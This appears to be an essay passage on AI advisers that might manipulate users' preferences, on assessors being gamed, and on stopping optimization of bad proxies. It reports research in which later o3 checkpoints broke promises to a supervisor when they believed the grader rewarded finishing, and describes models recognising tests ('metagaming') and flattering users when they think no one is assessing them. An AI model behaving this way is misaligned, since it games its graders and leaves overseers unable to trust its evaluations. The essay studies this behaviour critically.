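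An outside assessor can help by keeping the details of the test from the company, provided the company can't try several assessors and use whichever one passes its adviser. If each of five assessors has an independent 20% chance of passing a bad adviser, the chance that at least one will pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Independent errors make a bad adviser less likely to get through if it has to satisfy every assessor, but more likely if it needs only one. A regulator could prevent the company from choosing among assessors by assigning one.

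Shortening the optimization horizon also reduces the pressure, because the system is rewarded less for slowly changing people. But it encourages things like clickbait, whose harms come later.

### Tests a system can guess

A company could keep its tests secret or rotate them. Suppose an adviser can prepare users for three questions out of ten, and an assessor picks one at random. If inauthentic preferences pass a prepared question 90% of the time and an unprepared one 20% of the time, they pass 41% of the time overall, compared with 90% if the assessor asks the same prepared question every year. This calculation assumes that preparing for one question doesn't help with the others, but a stronger wish to teach might help with all ten.

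A capable AI may also guess what its assessors want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how this tendency develops during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones that score well. It used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

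A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves just like one that follows its developers' preferences as long as those preferences agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and textbooks. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If the copies coded differently, the difference showed whose preference they followed. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

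They then tested a more serious behavior than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
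|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late checkpoint when it predicted that honesty would score well would have judged it more trustworthy than the early one, even though the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it predicted the grader would reward.

This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, on some of which the increase was small or uncertain. The training documents may also have had effects beyond the beliefs they were meant to instil. None of the experiments involved advising people, but they do support the worry that an adviser might respect its users' autonomy mainly when it expects a grader to reward that. A good score wouldn't distinguish such an adviser from one that respects autonomy reliably.

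Correcting such a system may not help much either. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its graders reward. The adviser could learn that assessors dislike flattery and still flatter people when it thinks it isn't being assessed.

Even if the questions are secret, a system may still work out what kind of answer would please an assessor. When some models found a grader's preferences stated in a prompt, they recognised the setup as a test and sided with the users because they expected that to score well. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a model has been given "metagaming". A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. The signs of autonomy are easy to guess, since philosophers have been writing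 about endorsement and reasons for decades.

Højmark and colleagues used training documents partly to avoid this kind of suspicion. In the forum discussion *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a commenter asked whether their method works partly because nobody yet trains models on its results, which seems possible. The researchers doubt that it will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

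### Who notices when things get worse?

If every measure eventually becomes unreliable, developers could keep replacing them. Neth considers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to change the proxy as optimization proceeds. At each point, the proxy covers the features that currently matter most and least to the true goal, so the system gives up something unimportant to gain something important. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best achievable state.

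Neth points out that this requires someone to know how much every feature matters in every state, and to hold the features outside the proxy constant. A developer who could measure all of that wouldn't need a proxy. Using several proxies at once is more practical and sometimes helps, but they can all miss the same thing.

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires much less knowledge. Developers choose the best proxy they can find, optimize it until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling. Neth doesn't promise the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, since things might get worse immediately. But developers should at least avoid continuing to optimize a bad proxy as things get worse.

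This would have worked well in the earlier example, where the accountant's total value was her endorsement, x, plus her capacity to reconsider, y. An observer who noticed the total starting to fall could have stopped the adviser when the total was 6.58, up from 6 at the start.

But suppose the observer is the accountant, and she hardly minds losing the capacity to reconsider, which she would also use to notice that something was wrong. If she feels each unit of y only a tenth as strongly as a unit of x, her life seems to keep improving until y has fallen to about 0.86, when the total is about 5.05, well below where she started. If she doesn't feel the loss at all, she never calls a halt.

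Her friends may see it sooner, particularly if they don't use the adviser themselves, but they would still face two difficulties that Neth raises. The harm may not show until she has left her firm and started teaching. And if she is miserable in her first winter, the cause may be the adviser, a bad head teacher or a difficult class. A randomized comparison could help identify the adviser's average effect, but many other people would have taken the same advice before the results arrived.

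Stopping also doesn't undo what has already happened. Developers who overoptimize a piece of software can go back to last month's version. The company can switch off the adviser, but the accountant will probably still want to teach, and somebody will have to decide whether to help her.
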